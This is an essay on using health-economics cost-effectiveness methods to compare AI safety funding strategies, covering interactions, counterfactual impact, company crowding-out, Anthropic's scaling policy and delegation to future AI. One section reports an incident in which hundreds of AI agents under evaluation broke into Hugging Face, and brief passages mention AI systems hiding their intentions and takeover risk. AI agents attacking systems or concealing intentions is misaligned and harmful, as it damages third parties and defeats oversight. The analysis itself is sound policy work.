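Health services have the same problem when two treatments prevent the same illness. They usually measure benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. *Decision Making for Healthcare Resource Allocation* (Dakin and Gray, 2018) works through an example with statins, which lower cholesterol, and antihypertensives, which lower blood pressure. Both reduce heart attacks and strokes.

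If the health service will pay up to £20,000 per QALY, it should buy statins alone, because adding an antihypertensive for a patient already on a statin costs £54,760 for each extra QALY. An analyst who judges each drug separately would recommend both, since statins cost £13,541 per QALY and antihypertensives £16,119. Dakin and Gray note that NICE, which issues guidance to the health service in England, made separate decisions on the two drugs.

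Their remedy is to treat every combination as a rival option: neither drug, the statin, the antihypertensive, or both. The analyst ranks these by cost and calculates an incremental cost-effectiveness ratio for each step up:

incremental cost-effectiveness ratio = extra cost ÷ extra benefit

The analyst first has to remove dominated options, which are those for which another option costs less and does more. Extended dominance, as *Cost-Utility Analysis of Venous Thromboembolism Prophylaxis Strategies* defines it, rules out an option when a combination of two others would cost less and do more. The remaining options form the efficient frontier, and the analyst must compare each one with the next less expensive option on it.

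The table below shows the method's results for the running example. The last column values each point of risk reduction at $4M, because the funder can buy a point through C for that amount.

| Option | Cost | Risk reduction | Extra cost per extra point | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | 0 points | – | $0 |
| B | $10M | 5 points | $2M | $10M |
| A | $20M | 8 points | $3.3M | $12M |
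| A and B | $30M | 9 points | $10M | $6M |

The funder should keep moving down the table while an extra point costs less than $4M, so it should stop at A. Comparing the pair with doing nothing would instead favor funding both, because together they cost $30M for 9 points, or $3.3M per point, which looks cheaper than C. But that average includes a ninth point that costs $10M.

*Re-interpreting the data on the cost and effectiveness of population screening* shows the same mistake with a small invented example. One programme costs $145,000 and gains 150 years of life, or $967 per year of life gained. A larger one costs $300,000 and gains 250 years, or $1,200 per year gained. Someone choosing between them should look at the extra $155,000 and the extra 100 years, which come to $1,550 per extra year gained. Published studies can make this mistake too. *Appropriateness of strategy comparisons in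 cost-effectiveness analyses of infant pneumococcal vaccination* checked vaccine studies for it, such as when a study compared every vaccine with no vaccination although a better comparison was available.

Extended dominance can mislead in AI safety because a funder can't necessarily buy half of a research programme. A programme that costs $15M and cuts the risk by 5.5 points would lie between B and A, and an equal mixture of those two would also cost $15M but cut the risk by 6.5 points. A health service can create such a mixture by giving one treatment to half the patients and the other to the rest. If a funder can't do the equivalent, and has exactly $15M to spend and no option like C, the 5.5-point programme would be the right choice.

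The option used for comparison can distort the ratio too. *Some reflections on the use of inappropriate comparators in CEA* (Sacristán, Abellán-Perpiñán and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary treatment that costs $60,000 and yields 0.8 QALYs. Compared with a current treatment that costs $58,000 and yields 0.4 QALYs, it costs $5,000 per additional QALY. Compared with a reference treatment that costs $5,000 and yields 0.25 QALYs, it costs $100,000 per additional QALY. The new treatment looked good in the first comparison mainly because the current one was poor value. Similarly, a safety programme may look like good value when compared with an expensive programme that nobody should have funded. Sacristán and colleagues also say that analysts hardly ever apply the full rules for rival options in practice.

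One reason is the work involved, since ten strategies can be combined in 1,024 ways and each further strategy doubles the number. Dakin and Gray therefore suggest ignoring interactions that could not change the decision. An interaction can change the decision only if it works against the strategy's net benefit and is larger than that benefit. In the running example, B's 5 points are 2.5 more than its $10M would buy through C. The overlap of 4 points turns that gain into a loss of 1.5.

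Another shortcut is to choose A first and then judge B assuming A is in place. This works if A is clearly worth buying with or without B. It fails in the example, because A beats C by 3 points without B but trails it by 1 point with B. Analysts in the World Health Organization's CHOICE programme also simplify the search, by starting with the most cost-effective intervention and adding others one at a time, as Bertram, Lauer and colleagues (2021) explain in *Methods for the Economic Evaluation of Health Care Interventions for Priority Setting*. Here they would start with B and miss the best portfolio unless they also considered replacing B with A.

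Medical researchers can measure v(A and B) directly by running a factorial trial, in which they randomly assign patients to receive neither treatment, one of them, or both. Developers can do something similar with technical safeguards by attacking a model with no safeguards, with each one alone, and with all of them in place. Nobody can do this with a research field or an international agreement. When evidence is weak, Dakin and Gray advise using the most plausible assumption about the interaction and varying it, since leaving the interaction out amounts to assuming that it is zero. That seems right for AI safety too, where zero is often among the least plausible values.

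### How the form of the model decides the answer

When nobody can measure the joint effect of two strategies, people calculate it from a model. The mathematical form they choose for the model can determine whether the strategies are treated as substitutes or complements, before they have estimated any of its parameters.

Suppose a catastrophe happens only if a developer deploys a dangerous system, which has a probability of 0.4, and the people monitoring it fail to stop it in time, which has a probability of 0.5. The risk is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. Halving either probability lowers the risk by 10 percentage points, to 10%. Halving both lowers it by 15 points, to 5%. The second improvement lowers the risk by 5 points when the first is in place and by 10 when it isn't, so the two are substitutes.

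Suppose a good outcome requires two things: researchers find a way to align advanced systems, and developers use it. If each has a probability of 0.5, the chance of success is 25%. Raising either to 0.8 gives 40%, a gain of 15 points, while raising both gives 64%, a gain of 39. The second improvement is now worth 24 points, compared with 15 alone. The two strategies are complements because each makes the other more valuable, so the formula for overlap gives a negative result of 15 + 15 − 39 = −9 points.

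| | Neither improved | One improved | Both improved | What the second adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe needs two failures | 20% risk | 10% risk | 5% risk | 5 points |
| Success needs two achievements | 25% success | 40% success | 64% success | 24 points |

Both models multiply two probabilities. The difference is in what the product represents. If risk is *q*₁ × *q*₂, then a small cut in *q*₁ saves an amount proportional to *q*₂, and anyone who lowers *q*₂ makes that cut less valuable. If success is *s*₁ × *s*₂, a small rise in *s*₁ gains an amount proportional to *s*₂, and anyone who raises *s*₂ makes it more valuable. In general:

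- A and B are substitutes if v(A and B) is less than v(A) + v(B).
- They are complements if v(A and B) is greater than v(A) + v(B).
- They are independent if the two are equal.

Some strategies complement each other so strongly that neither should be judged alone. Dakin and Gray give the example of trastuzumab, a breast cancer drug, and the test that identifies the patients it can help. The test has no health benefit if nobody will be treated afterwards. Similarly, the value of testing an AI model for dangerous capabilities depends on what the developer will do if the test finds them.

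Much of the disagreement about safety portfolios may come from people having different models in mind. Some people picture a series of barriers, any one of which could prevent disaster, so they see each new barrier as less urgent than the last. Others think a set of tasks must all go well, and regard completing only half of them as nearly useless. Both models can be right about different parts of the problem.

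The complementarity also depends on how likely the failures are. If each of the two required achievements already has a probability of 0.98, raising one to 0.99 adds 0.98 percentage points to the probability of success, and raising both adds 1.97, almost exactly double. The complementarity is therefore very weak when both achievements are already likely, so an optimist can reasonably value the two strategies separately, but a pessimist who accepts the same model can't.

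For substitutes, health economists have a standard assumption. If two interventions lower the same rate, Bertram and colleagues multiply their effects:

current rate = rate with no intervention × (1 − *c*₁*e*₁) × (1 − *c*₂*e*₂)

Here *c* is the share of people an intervention reaches and *e* is how much it lowers the rate among them. If half of all developers used a monitoring tool that prevents 80% of their accidents, it would prevent 40% of all accidents.

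This assumption reproduces the running example exactly if the risk starts at 10%. A then removes 80% of the risk and B removes half of it. A leaves 2%, B leaves 5%, and both together leave 10% × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1%, which is a reduction of 9 points. So an overlap of 4 points need not mean that the strategies do the same thing or share a weakness. It can arise simply because A leaves less risk for B to reduce. (A common cause that made both fail at once would increase the overlap further.)

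Under the same assumption, the overlap equals v(A) × v(B) divided by the starting risk. If the starting risk is 20%, strategies that individually cut it by 8 and 5 points should overlap by 2 points, so together they should cut it by 11. If the starting risk is 40%, the overlap should be 1 point. A funder who believes the starting risk is 40% but still expects an overlap of 4 points therefore needs a more specific reason, such as both programmes solving the same technical problem.

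### Why shared uncertainty cancels

It may be possible to compare two safety strategies even though estimates of how much each achieves are very uncertain. Some of the uncertainty may concern a benefit that both strategies deliver, and that part doesn't affect which is better.

In the running example, A's 8 points consist of 4 that B would also deliver and 4 that only A delivers. B's 5 points consist of the same 4 and 1 of its own. Suppose the funder is sure of the separate parts but has no idea how large the shared part is. Call it *s*:

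v(A) − v(B) = (*s* + 4) − (*s* + 1) = 3

If *s* could be anything from 0 to 8, then A is worth between 4 and 12 points and B between 1 and 9. Although these ranges overlap, A always beats B by exactly 3 points, because *s* changes both values by the same amount. An analyst who simulates the comparison therefore has to draw one value of *s* and use it for both strategies. Drawing a separate value for each would wrongly make the 3-point difference look uncertain.

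The cancellation survives the addition of costs. A with $10M on C beats B with $20M on C by half a point, whatever *s* is. Average value, by contrast, changes with *s*. If *s* is below 2, A yields more points per dollar than B, and if it is above 2, B yields more, although the difference between the portfolios hasn't changed. This is a good reason to compare differences and not ratios. *Aligning opportunity cost and net benefit criteria* makes the general point about health spending, where the usual difference is:

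net benefit = value of one unit of health × extra health − extra cost

Net benefits can be added and subtracted consistently across several options, and cost-effectiveness ratios can't.

The size of the shared part does matter when the funder compares either strategy with something that lacks it. A with $10M on C achieves 6.5 + *s* points, and $30M on C achieves 7.5, so the funder should choose A only if *s* is more than 1. The shared part also doesn't cancel completely if the two strategies deliver it to different degrees. If A would deliver all of it and B only 60%, 40% of the uncertainty about *s* remains in the comparison.

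Uncertainty that multiplies both totals is different because it can change how the money should be spent, even though it doesn't change the ranking of A and B by total effect. If both totals were twice as high as they should be, A would still beat B, but by 1.5 points, which would no longer justify another $10M when C offers 2.5.

### Soto's model of alignment and cooperation work

Martín Soto's *Comparing Alignment to other AGI interventions* (2024) uses this kind of calculation to examine whether the next unit of effort could be better used on cooperation between AI systems than on alignment. Most of its basic model replicates unpublished work by Hjalmar Wijk and Tristan Cook.

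The model contains many powerful agents, which might be AI systems on Earth or the systems that different civilisations build. Each agent has either roughly "our values" (those of the people choosing the intervention) or other values, and is either cooperative or not. The funder can make one agent more likely to have our values, more likely to be cooperative if it has them, or more likely to be cooperative if it doesn't.

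Soto measures total value, *U*, by mixing two extreme outcomes. *U*⁺ is the value of a future in which bargaining goes as well as possible for agents with our values, *U*⁻ is the value of one in which it goes as badly as possible, and *b* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how successful bargaining is:

*U* = *b* × *U*⁺ + (1 − *b*) × *U*⁻

The remaining inputs describe the agents. In the table, V stands for having our values and C for being cooperative. These names are slightly simpler than Soto's.

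| Input | Meaning |
|---|---|
| F(V) | share of all resources held by agents with our values |
| F(C given V) | cooperative share of the agents with our values |
| F(C given not V) | cooperative share of the other agents |
| P(V) | probability that the agent we influence has our values |
| P(C given V) | probability that it is cooperative if it has our values |
| P(C given not V) | probability that it is cooperative if it doesn't |
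| *r* | share of all resources that this agent represents |
| *t* | how much one unit of effort changes the relevant probability |

Soto then calculates partial derivatives. A partial derivative is the rate at which one quantity changes when a single input changes and the others stay fixed. The effect of an intervention is a product of several such rates: how much effort changes our agent, how much our agent changes the population of agents, and how much that population changes *U*. For work on making an agent with our values cooperative, the product is:

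gain = (*U*⁺ − *U*⁻) × ∂*b*/∂F(C given V) × *r* × P(V) ÷ F(V) × *t*

The term ∂*b*/∂F(C given V) measures how much bargaining improves when a larger share of the agents with our values is cooperative. The formula for an agent without our values is the same, except that "not V" replaces V throughout, so 1 − P(V) replaces P(V) and 1 − F(V) replaces F(V).

Suppose that agents with our values are just as likely to deal with strangers as with one another. More cooperation within a group then improves bargaining in proportion to the group's size. Our values may be rare, so making that group more cooperative may do little good overall. But a single agent is also a larger part of a small group, so it changes the group's average more. These two effects cancel exactly, and if *k* is the constant of proportionality, the gains become:

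- cooperation if the agent has our values: *k* × *r* × (*U*⁺ − *U*⁻) × P(V) × *t*
- cooperation if it doesn't: *k* × *r* × (*U*⁺ − *U*⁻) × (1 − P(V)) × *t*

Everything except P(V) and *t* is the same in both lines. If the two kinds of work are equally tractable, the funder should, in Soto's words, "make cooperative the kind of system most likely to happen". If the funder thinks there is a 30% chance of alignment, making misaligned systems cooperative is worth 70/30, or about 2.3, times as much as making aligned ones cooperative. The result reverses if effort changes a misaligned system less than 43% as much as an aligned one. Clifton and his co-authors expect people to have little control over misaligned systems, so the result could easily reverse.

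The gain from alignment has two parts. One is the direct benefit of having more agents with our values, which depends on how *U*⁺ and *U*⁻ change as F(V) rises. The other is its effect on bargaining. In general that part is complicated, because changing an agent's values moves it from one group to another and alters the average cooperativeness of both. If agents meet at random as before, and bargaining depends only on the overall share of cooperative agents, it simplifies to:

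*k* × *r* × (*U*⁺ − *U*⁻) × [P(C given V) − P(C given not V)] × *t*

Alignment therefore improves bargaining only to the extent that it makes a system more cooperative. If aligned and misaligned systems would be equally cooperative, alignment provides none of the benefit of cooperation work.

For example, suppose P(V) is 0.4, P(C given V) is 0.7 and P(C given not V) is 0.3. The probability that the agent is cooperative is then 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.46. The table shows how much this probability increases when one input rises by 0.1, first with P(V) at 0.4 and then at 0.8.

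| Input that rises by 0.1 | P(V) = 0.4 | P(V) = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| P(V) | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| P(C given V) | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| P(C given not V) | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Progress in alignment doubles the value of making aligned systems cooperative and cuts the value of making misaligned systems cooperative by two thirds. Work on aligned systems is therefore a complement to alignment and work on misaligned systems a substitute, which is a reason to split "conflict research" into parts before comparing it with anything else. Because these values change as alignment progresses, the derivatives are valid only for small changes. A funder who expects a large alignment programme to go ahead should calculate the value of cooperation work at the P(V) the programme would produce.

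### Weak inputs

Soto considers *U*⁺, *U*⁻ and *b* the least grounded inputs. *U*⁻ depends heavily on how often agents would punish or take revenge on one another. *U*⁺ depends on ethics, since a person with cosmopolitan values may be happy with a future that mostly belongs to others, while a person with parochial values won't be. All three drop out when the funder compares the two kinds of cooperation work, provided that good bargaining is better than bad. They remain when the funder compares cooperation with alignment, because cooperation work has no counterpart to alignment's direct benefit. The model is therefore most reliable for comparing the two kinds of cooperation work, although fewer people were asking about that comparison.

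Even the more reliable result depends on whom agents deal with. Agents with similar values may understand each other more easily or prefer to trade with each other, which would make cooperation among agents with our values matter more than the simple rule implies. The size of a group could also affect bargaining. Soto suggests that things might become more stable if the share of agents with our values rose from 50% to 95%, but less stable if it rose from 0% to 1%, so it is unclear whether increasing the share would raise or lower stability.

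The model also assumes that each unit of effort has the same effect as the last. Soto defends this as a fair approximation when nobody knows whether the next thousand hours of research will produce a breakthrough or nothing. The approximation is poor for engineering work that achieves nothing until it is finished. If a cooperation technique needs $10M of development before any company can use it, the first $1M has no value unless someone provides the rest.

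In his follow-up post, Soto adds the idea that one civilisation's choice is evidence about what similar civilisations choose. If ours works on cooperation, others like it probably do too, and perhaps do less of something else. He found that even small correlations of this kind could decide the comparison in many cases, but he warned that the reasoning behind them is more speculative. A funder who doubts that reasoning can return to the basic model by setting the correlations to zero.

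Soto also built more complex versions that represent trade, conflict and escalation directly, and varied their inputs. He reports that cooperation work is competitive with alignment over even a moderately wide range of inputs, though strong views about some of them, such as how AI systems come to have their values, can drastically change the result. His post omits the details of these analyses, so readers can't check which inputs matter most. A wide range of inputs also tends to include some under which almost any intervention looks valuable. His finding is a reason not to dismiss cooperation work, but it is too weak a basis for a funder to decide how to divide $30M.

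## Estimating what others would do anyway

The calculations so far value B at 5 points on the assumption that nobody would pursue it without the funder's grant. If another foundation might fund B anyway, the grant achieves less. To estimate how much less, the funder should identify who else might do the work, estimate how likely they are to do it and when, compare the quality of their work, and consider what they would do with their time and money if the funder supported B.

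Leaving the date aside for now, let *r* be the probability that others do the work if the funder doesn't, *q* the value of their version as a share of the funder's, and *d* the value of what they would otherwise do. If a strategy is worth *v*, then:

counterfactual impact = *v* − *r* × (*q* × *v* − *d*)

Suppose nobody is pursuing A, so B is worth 5 points. There is a 60% chance that another foundation would pay for B, using a weaker team that would achieve 80% as much. The answer then depends on what that foundation would do with its $10M if the funder got there first:

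| Other foundation's alternative | *d* | Impact of funding B |
|---|---|---|
| It funds C | 2.5 points | 4.1 points |
| It achieves nothing | 0 points | 2.6 points |
| It speeds up dangerous development | −1 point | 2.0 points |

The funder could gain 2.5 points by spending the same money on C, provided nobody else would have done that work. B is clearly better than C if the other foundation has a good alternative use for its money, but worse if that money would do harm.

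### Who else might do it, and how well

AI companies are increasingly the ones most likely to do safety work anyway. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how the work of making models safe has been moving from universities to these companies.

People also do safety work while trying to do something else. Comments on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, give several examples. One commenter, who installs AI models in hospital radiology clinics, has had to develop further models to catch unusual images. Another quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel on a cleaning robot. If its developers reward it only for removing dust, it may throw out dusty valuables or rip apart a couch cushion to reach the dust inside. Nobody would want such a robot, so its developers have to solve a small alignment problem before they can sell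 it.

The commenters disagree about how much such work helps to prevent catastrophe. One thought that an 80% discount was much too small for safety work outside the effective altruism movement, because alignment probably needs people who concentrate on it. Another guessed that researchers who don't know about the larger risk might produce 10% less useful work or 98% less. If others were certain to do B and would achieve nothing if they didn't, the funder's impact would be 0.5 points with a 10% discount and 4.9 points with a 98% discount.

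### Work that would only have happened later

Some grants pay for work that nobody else would ever have done. Others only make work happen sooner, and their value depends on what happens during the time gained.

Suppose B's 5 points come from protecting against dangers spread evenly over the next ten years, at half a point a year. If nobody else would do B, funding it now is worth the full 5 points. If another team would finish the same work two years later, funding it now adds two years of protection, worth 1 point. A funder who thinks these two cases are equally likely should value B at 3 points.

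The result changes if the danger is concentrated in time:

| When the danger arises | Others never do B | Others do B two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over ten years | 5 points | 1 point |
| Entirely in the first two years | 5 points | 5 points |
| Entirely after the first two years | 5 points | 0 points |

So getting a result two years early can be worth anywhere from nothing to the full value of the result. The table leaves out two other benefits. Other researchers may build on the early result, and the team that would have done the work later can do something else.

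### When companies would pay for it themselves

AI companies have commercial reasons to invest in safety, which protects their brand and prevents accidents that could lead to lawsuits or regulation. Some people in the field conclude that much outside safety work has almost no counterfactual impact. They argue that a company will fund safety until its last dollar there brings as much commercial benefit as its last dollar on capabilities (making AI systems more powerful). If outsiders then supply more safety work of the same kind, the next dollar of safety becomes less valuable to the company, so it spends less on safety and more on capabilities.

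Suppose a company would spend $100M on monitoring its models, and a foundation pays for $10M of equally useful research that anyone can use. If the company can always invest more in capabilities at the same rate of return, it will cut its own monitoring budget to $90M. The total stays at $100M, and the foundation has in effect given the company $10M for capabilities. Other companies that use the research can save money too.

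The company would cut its budget by less if spending more on capabilities also had diminishing returns. With a fixed total budget, and for small changes:

share displaced = *s* ÷ (*s* + *c*)

*s* is how fast the commercial return on safety spending falls with each extra dollar, and *c* is the same for capabilities. If *c* is zero, the company offsets the whole $10M. If *c* is a quarter of *s*, it offsets $8M. Companies spend so much more on capabilities than on safety that a few million dollars probably makes little difference to the return on capabilities, which favours the pessimistic answer that the company offsets nearly all of the $10M.

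The argument applies only to work that companies want. It gives little reason to avoid catastrophic-risk research with no commercial use, ambitious alignment work whose benefits would come much later, or work on ways to verify an international treaty. Supporters of the argument therefore recommend such work, along with political advocacy. They admit that companies might respond to more advocacy by spending more on lobbying, but expect this to cancel only part of the benefit.

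Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) made a more cautious version of the same case in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, addressing what they call public-interest institutions, such as governments and philanthropic foundations. Alignment research both reduces risk and makes AI systems more useful, often through the same technique. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, can make a model better at summarising text and more likely to decline harmful requests. Companies already have strong reasons to make their products useful, so public money for that purpose may add little or replace what companies would have spent.

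Guest and colleagues give several reasons why companies are more likely to neglect large-scale risks. A company that spends on safety while its rivals don't is at a competitive disadvantage. Usefulness is also easier to measure than a reduction in the chance of disaster, and a company may keep most of the profit from a risky system while society bears most of the harm. They recommend that public-interest institutions choose work with the highest ratio of risk reduction to added usefulness. Their examples include making systems averse to gaining power and creating small, misaligned models to study how misalignment arises.

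They don't tell institutions to fund only those topics, since experts disagree about the ratios and others may already have taken the best opportunities. An institution that spends a lot may have only grants with moderately good ratios left. The rule is sensible at the margin, and it doesn't require companies to replace outside work dollar for dollar.

### How much do companies really adjust?

There seem to be no published estimates of how much a company cuts its safety budget when outsiders do more, but the funder needs only a rough answer. B beats C only if companies would otherwise have supplied less than 50% of B's 5 points. That threshold is lower if companies use the money they save to speed up dangerous development.

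The share may be lower partly because companies take time to adjust. If a company has already set its budget and hired its staff, outside work adds to the total until the company changes them. Outside researchers may also do different work. A company under commercial pressure may aim for good scores on safety tests, while people who worry about catastrophe are more likely to look for problems that the tests miss. Supporters of the displacement argument accept this and consider it a good reason for such people to work inside AI companies.

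A company's safety spending also depends on more than commercial return. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) describes how Anthropic, the AI company where he works, made its models resistant to users who want help with chemical and biological weapons. Staff in many departments had to build filters into products, deal with customers the filters wrongly blocked, and decide whom to exempt. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have done this without something like its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. He has a reason to favor the policy because he helped develop it, but he also says he is unsure whether the filters were worth the effort. If he is right that Anthropic needed such a policy, a company can neglect safety work for lack of coordination even when it has the money, and outsiders who change its priorities may achieve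 more than those who supply research.

### Safer systems and bolder use

A company can also respond to outside safety work by taking more risks. Economists call this risk compensation, as when drivers respond to safer cars by driving more dangerously. *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes this from crowding out, in which the company does less safety work itself.

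The post models a company that does no safety work of its own and chooses how capable a system to deploy. The company's expected benefit is the probability of survival multiplied by (*C* + *k*), where *C* is the system's capability and *k* is how much better life without AI is than catastrophe. If outsiders supply an amount of safety work *S*, a simple formula with the properties the post describes is:

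probability of survival = *e*^(−*C*/*S*)

The company does best by choosing *C* = *S* − *k*, or by not deploying at all if *S* is below *k*. With *k* set at 1, the results are:

| Safety work, *S* | Capability chosen, *C* | Probability of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% |

More safety work makes catastrophe more likely here, because the company then deploys systems it would otherwise have considered too dangerous. The post compares this to aviation. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them and there would be fewer crashes.

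The result is extreme because the model assumes the company's gains from capability have no limit. If those gains run out, the company eventually stops taking bigger risks, and further safety work makes survival more likely again. In aviation, later improvements greatly reduced the chance of a crash per flight. The post leaves open how large the effect is for AI, so it is mainly a reason to ask whether a safety technique would lead a company to release something it would otherwise hold back. Guest and colleagues call the worst case a dangerous valley, in which a system is safe enough for its developer to want to deploy but not safe enough for society to benefit.

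### Fewer warning signs, less effort later

Proponents of the displacement argument add a second one, which would matter even if companies never cut their budgets directly. Visible failures of AI systems alarm companies, governments and the public, who then put more effort into safety. That effort reduces visible failures, so people become less alarmed and relax. On this view, outside work that prevents visible failures has little lasting effect because others respond by doing less.

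How little depends on how strongly people respond. Suppose each unit of safety effort prevents *b* warning signs, and each warning sign leads others to add *a* units of effort. If both relationships are proportional, then:

share of outside effort that survives = 1 ÷ (1 + *ab*)

Half of the outside effort remains if *ab* is 1, and a tenth remains if *ab* is 9. The offset is complete only if companies and governments keep adjusting their effort until the number of warning signs reaches a fixed level they will tolerate, as a thermostat does with temperature. Nobody seems to have measured *a* or *b*, and both probably vary a lot. For example, a single dramatic failure may change more minds than many small ones.

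Some supporters go further and say that preventing early warning signs can be slightly harmful. While AI systems are too weak to take over the world even without safeguards, failures are survivable and might persuade governments to agree on a treaty. Companies should therefore perhaps delay some safeguards until systems become dangerous enough to need them. From then on, the safeguards are essential, because the next failure might be a takeover.

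Waiting is risky because nobody knows exactly when systems will become that dangerous. Suppose that holding back a safeguard creates a 10% chance of a major warning incident, that such an incident has a 20% chance of leading to a treaty, and that the treaty would cut catastrophe risk by 10 percentage points. The expected gain is 0.1 × 0.2 × 10, or 0.2 points. If there is also a 1% chance that systems are already dangerous enough for the missing safeguard to raise the risk by 20 points, the expected loss is also 0.2 points. That 1% chance cancels the whole benefit, even before counting the harm to people whom the warning incident injures or robs.

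Waiting may also fail to achieve its purpose. Small failures can prompt safety work that prevents the larger failures that would persuade more people. Governments may do too little after a serious incident, or do the wrong thing. An AI system that hides its intentions may give no warning, so people can relax while the danger grows. Tests that reveal hidden problems are a better strategy than leaving known weaknesses unfixed, because they produce warning signs without a real accident.

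### The Hugging Face incident as a change of baseline

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

Supporters of both arguments believe the incident gave companies much stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety and made companies and governments more aware of the risk. They think a visible failure had become more likely because AI systems had become more capable and harder to align while OpenAI's safety effort had not kept up.

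If they are right, a grant that was worthwhile in June may not have been by September. Suppose that B is research on monitoring AI agents, that companies would do it 80% as well as the funder's team if they did it, and that the money they would save by not doing it has no other effect. If the chance that companies would do it rose from 30% to 70% after the incident, the value of funding B fell from 3.8 points to 2.2, and C became the better choice. Political advocacy may have become more valuable over the same months, because politicians who have heard of a real attack are more willing to listen.

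These probabilities are invented, and the actual change could be much smaller. Companies may also lose interest once the incident fades from memory, so before withdrawing support, a funder should ask what they have hired people to do.

### "Others will build it anyway"

AI companies apply the same kind of baseline to the harm they might do. A company that believes its rivals will build dangerous systems anyway can argue that pausing would prevent little harm and might even increase the risk.

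Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect in February 2026, argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Under earlier versions, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

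News reports said that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead. In fact it has stopped promising to pause in that case. Anthropic still promises to delay development as needed in either of two situations:

- It has clear evidence that it is well ahead in building a "highly capable" model. It will then delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
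- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

Both promises cover only models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, adds that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too.

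Anthropic can also justify going ahead with a marginal risk analysis, arguing that its own systems add relatively little to the risk that other companies' systems unavoidably create. If this argument plays a major role in a decision, Anthropic must publish its reasoning about competitors and get approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

Karnofsky defends the change partly by questioning what a pause would achieve. He expects that some companies close behind would see it as a chance to overtake, and that the public would find Anthropic alarmist. He thinks a company leading the race is better placed to propose that everyone slow down than one that has dropped out. He also says the old policy distorted the company's judgement, because admitting that a model had crossed a danger threshold would have triggered requirements it couldn't meet without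 stopping for years.

Williams and Freund largely accept this reasoning in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside assessment from the research organisation GovAI. They were less worried than others about losing the pledge because they already doubted that Anthropic would keep it, and dropping a promise has little counterfactual impact if the company would have broken it anyway. An escape clause also let the company lower its protections if a competitor reached the same danger threshold without equivalent ones.

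The main objection is that competitors' behaviour depends partly on what a company itself does, so it can't be treated as a fixed baseline. Williams and Freund note that 11 other companies adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic published its own in 2023. If Anthropic's example helped raise their standards, its retreat could help lower them. Anthropic also used to start with strong future protections and relax them if rivals did less, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. One commenter on Karnofsky's post argued that a careful company can no longer call itself careful if it keeps pace with a reckless one.

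Whether a pause by Anthropic would reduce risk depends on how other companies respond. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if every company continues, 21% if Anthropic pauses alone and less careful rivals take over, and 17% if its pause persuades others to slow down. Pausing then lowers the expected risk if the chance of persuading them is above 25%. Karnofsky evidently thinks the chance is low in the present political climate, though he wrote this before the Hugging Face incident. He accepts that a pause could be right in future and objects only to promising one in advance.

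Karnofsky's case against promising more is stronger than the general case for going ahead. He opposes firmer commitments about competitors because it is very hard for Anthropic to know what protections its rivals have or how capable their unreleased models are. But a marginal risk analysis needs the same information. Williams and Freund warn that keeping the old pledge and then using the escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to understate the risk it was adding. That temptation remains under the new policy, and the requirement for outside review of Anthropic's reports is narrow.

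Even if rivals would build the same system, the date still matters. If they are a year behind, a company that goes ahead now brings the danger forward by a year and gives everyone preparing for it a year less. If every company reasons that its rivals would build the system anyway, each can call its own contribution small while together they create most of the risk.

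## Deciding which work can be left to later AI systems

The "others" who might do a piece of safety work anyway include future AI systems. If AI systems will soon do safety research faster and better than people can, a programme funded today may only produce results that those systems would have produced a little later. This argument lowers the value of nearly every strategy, so it is the broadest case of what the LessWrong commenter calls "strategy-swallowing".

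The online post *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* describes the plan behind the argument, which its author rejects. Developers would build an AI system at least as good as human experts at AI research, have it solve the alignment problem, and then deploy safe AI. Research is a narrower task than everything a general AI would have to do, so a system that can do research might arrive first.

For delegation to replace a particular piece of present work, four things have to be true:

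1. AI systems become capable of the work soon enough to be useful.
2. People can trust the results.
3. Someone directs the systems to this task and not to something more profitable.
4. The systems finish before people make the decision that the work should inform.

Let *P* be the probability that all four hold, and *f* the share of the benefit that delegation then recovers. Then:

share of its value that present work keeps = 1 − *P* × *f*

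If *P* is 0.7 and delegation recovers 90% of the benefit, present work keeps 1 − (0.7 × 0.9), or 37%, of its value. This calculation uses the earlier formula for counterfactual impact, treating later AI systems as the others who might do the work and assuming they have nothing else of value to do.

A *P* of 0.7 is fairly optimistic. Someone who gives the four premises probabilities of 0.95, 0.85, 0.95 and 0.91, each assuming the previous ones hold, gets 0.70.

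In the running example, B cuts catastrophe risk by 5 points if nobody pursues A. If B keeps 37% of that reduction, it cuts risk by 1.85 points. The funder should then spend the $10M on C, which cuts risk by 2.5 points, provided C is work that nobody can delegate. With *f* at 0.9, B is the better choice only if *P* is below about 0.56.

A development that supports one premise can also weaken another. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #193* quotes Anthropic's amended filing for a share sale, in which the company warns investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated AI progress. Faster progress makes capable systems more likely to arrive soon, but it also brings forward the decisions about the next generation of systems, so the research has to be finished sooner.

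### When the work matters only if delegation fails

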